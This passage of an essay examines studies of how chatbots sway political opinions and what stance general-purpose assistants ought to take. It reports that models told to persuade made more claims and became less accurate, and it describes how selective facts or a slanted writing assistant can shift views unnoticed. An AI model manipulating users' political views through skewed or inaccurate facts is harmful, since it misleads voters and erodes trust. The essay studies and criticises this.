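In the second, Hause Lin and colleagues had models argue for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 U.S. presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, later tested seven newer models and compared them with real campaign advertisements. The three teams used different scales, so their effect sizes aren't directly comparable.

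| Experiment | Participants | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 in Britain | 8.3 points when told only to be persuasive, 10.6 when told to use facts and evidence | 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month |
| Lin and colleagues | 2,306 in the U.S., 1,530 in Canada, 2,118 in Poland | Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris, likely Harris voters 1.5 towards Trump; about 10 points in Canada and Poland | Part of the effect lasted over a month |
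| Chen and colleagues | 19,145 in two experiments | In the first, support for in-state tuition for illegal immigrants rose 20 points after a chat and 14 after an advertisement | Opinions measured only right after the chat |

The figure for how long Lin's effects lasted comes from an updated version of *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field.

Hackenburg and colleagues also looked at what made the models persuasive. Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than half a point, though many people fear that AI will tailor its arguments to each voter. Conversation helped more, as GPT-4o moved people 41 percent further in a chat than with a 200-word message. The most effective strategy the researchers tested was supplying facts, or at least claims that sounded factual. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more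 than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Chen and colleagues could not fully replicate the result about facts, because the same instruction made GPT-4.1 less persuasive. They found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least, though even Grok outperformed the advertisements. This comparison somewhat favors the chatbots, because an advertisement lasted a minute at most, while a typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words in reply to what the participant said.

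The result for Claude is awkward for Anthropic, which has trained it on traits including "I do not generate rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views." In Chen's first experiment, every model, including Claude Sonnet 4, agreed to argue the assigned side in every conversation. Anthropic could reply that an ordinary argument about the minimum wage isn't "undue", but a rule so open to interpretation won't restrain many campaigns.

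All three teams told the models to persuade, and participants were paid, which gave them a reason to keep reading. The results therefore apply best to businesses that set a viewpoint and hide it, and less to an assistant that only leans towards one side. An older experiment is more useful for that second case. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, some with a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one answer. People who used it tended to take its side in their posts, and their own opinions in a later survey had moved the same way, even though nobody had tried to argue with them.

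These experiments don't show how many votes an assistant could change, because someone can move four points towards a candidate and still vote for the other one. But they do suggest that an assistant can influence voters without stating opinions. If much of the persuasion comes from facts, a summary of gun research that leaves out half the studies may influence readers more than "I support gun control" would. A developer worried about its model's influence should spend more effort on which facts the model selects than on how it talks about itself.

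### More restraint or more variety

A judge who gives a lecture on abortion reaches a few hundred people, who can hear a different judge the following week. An assistant that volunteered its opinion on abortion would give far more people the same opinion. This is a good argument for assistants to show more restraint than judges about offering opinions and endorsing candidates, but not for withholding information. The UK researchers who surveyed voters also ran trials in which talking to a chatbot improved people's political knowledge about as much as searching the internet did.

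Restraint also has a weakness at this scale. If three or four companies all decide that a question is settled, or that a view is too marginal to mention, hardly any user will hear otherwise. Assistants with openly different political views could prevent this. A country with socialist, conservative and religious newspapers doesn't need any of them to be neutral, and an assistant might likewise come in several clearly labeled versions.

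Variety can work like this only if the assistants differ in practice, and Gab's Arya shows that building a model on conservative principles doesn't guarantee that. People would also have to consult more than one assistant, and most would probably choose the one that agrees with them. Judges with different politics moderate each other because they sit on the same panel and must produce one ruling. Two partisan assistants respond separately and don't have to address each other's arguments, so each could pull its users further from the center.

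Restraint therefore seems the better default for a general-purpose assistant, since people didn't choose it for its politics. Partisan assistants can exist alongside it if they are clearly labeled. Competition between restrained assistants is still valuable, because a user who suspects that one has left something out can ask another. But this helps only if each company decides for itself what is contested, which is one more reason for a government not to decide this for all of them through its contracts.

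### Civil servants and mediators

Some jobs require people to serve both sides of a political dispute without ruling on it. British civil servants work for whichever party wins. Their code requires them to serve the government to the best of their ability whatever their own beliefs, and to behave so that a future government of another party could trust them too. Unlike judges, they take instructions, as AI assistants do. A civil servant who opposes a tax cut will still draft the minister's speech in favor of it, but must not deceive the minister or Parliament about what the tax cut will cost.

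This is a better model than the judge for an assistant that works under a business's instructions. The business may decide which side the assistant argues, but it may not have the assistant mislead its users. The comparison is too generous to the business in one respect, because ministers get their authority from an election and answer for how they use it, while a company that instructs a chatbot to oppose affirmative action has only paid for access.

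Mediators help people in a dispute reach their own agreement. American standards for mediators put the parties' right to decide for themselves first, and require a mediator who can't stay impartial to withdraw. Mediators often meet each side alone, and this is the closest any of these jobs comes to a conversation with an assistant. A good mediator may help a tenant make her strongest case against her landlord and warn her where it is weak. The landlord can't hear this, but he accepts it because the mediator will do the same for him.

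An assistant can offer the same arrangement to people who disagree about abortion, provided each side has some way to know that the other is getting equal help. But it should not adopt the mediator's aim of getting the parties to settle, because someone who asks for help thinking about abortion hasn't asked to be moved towards a compromise.
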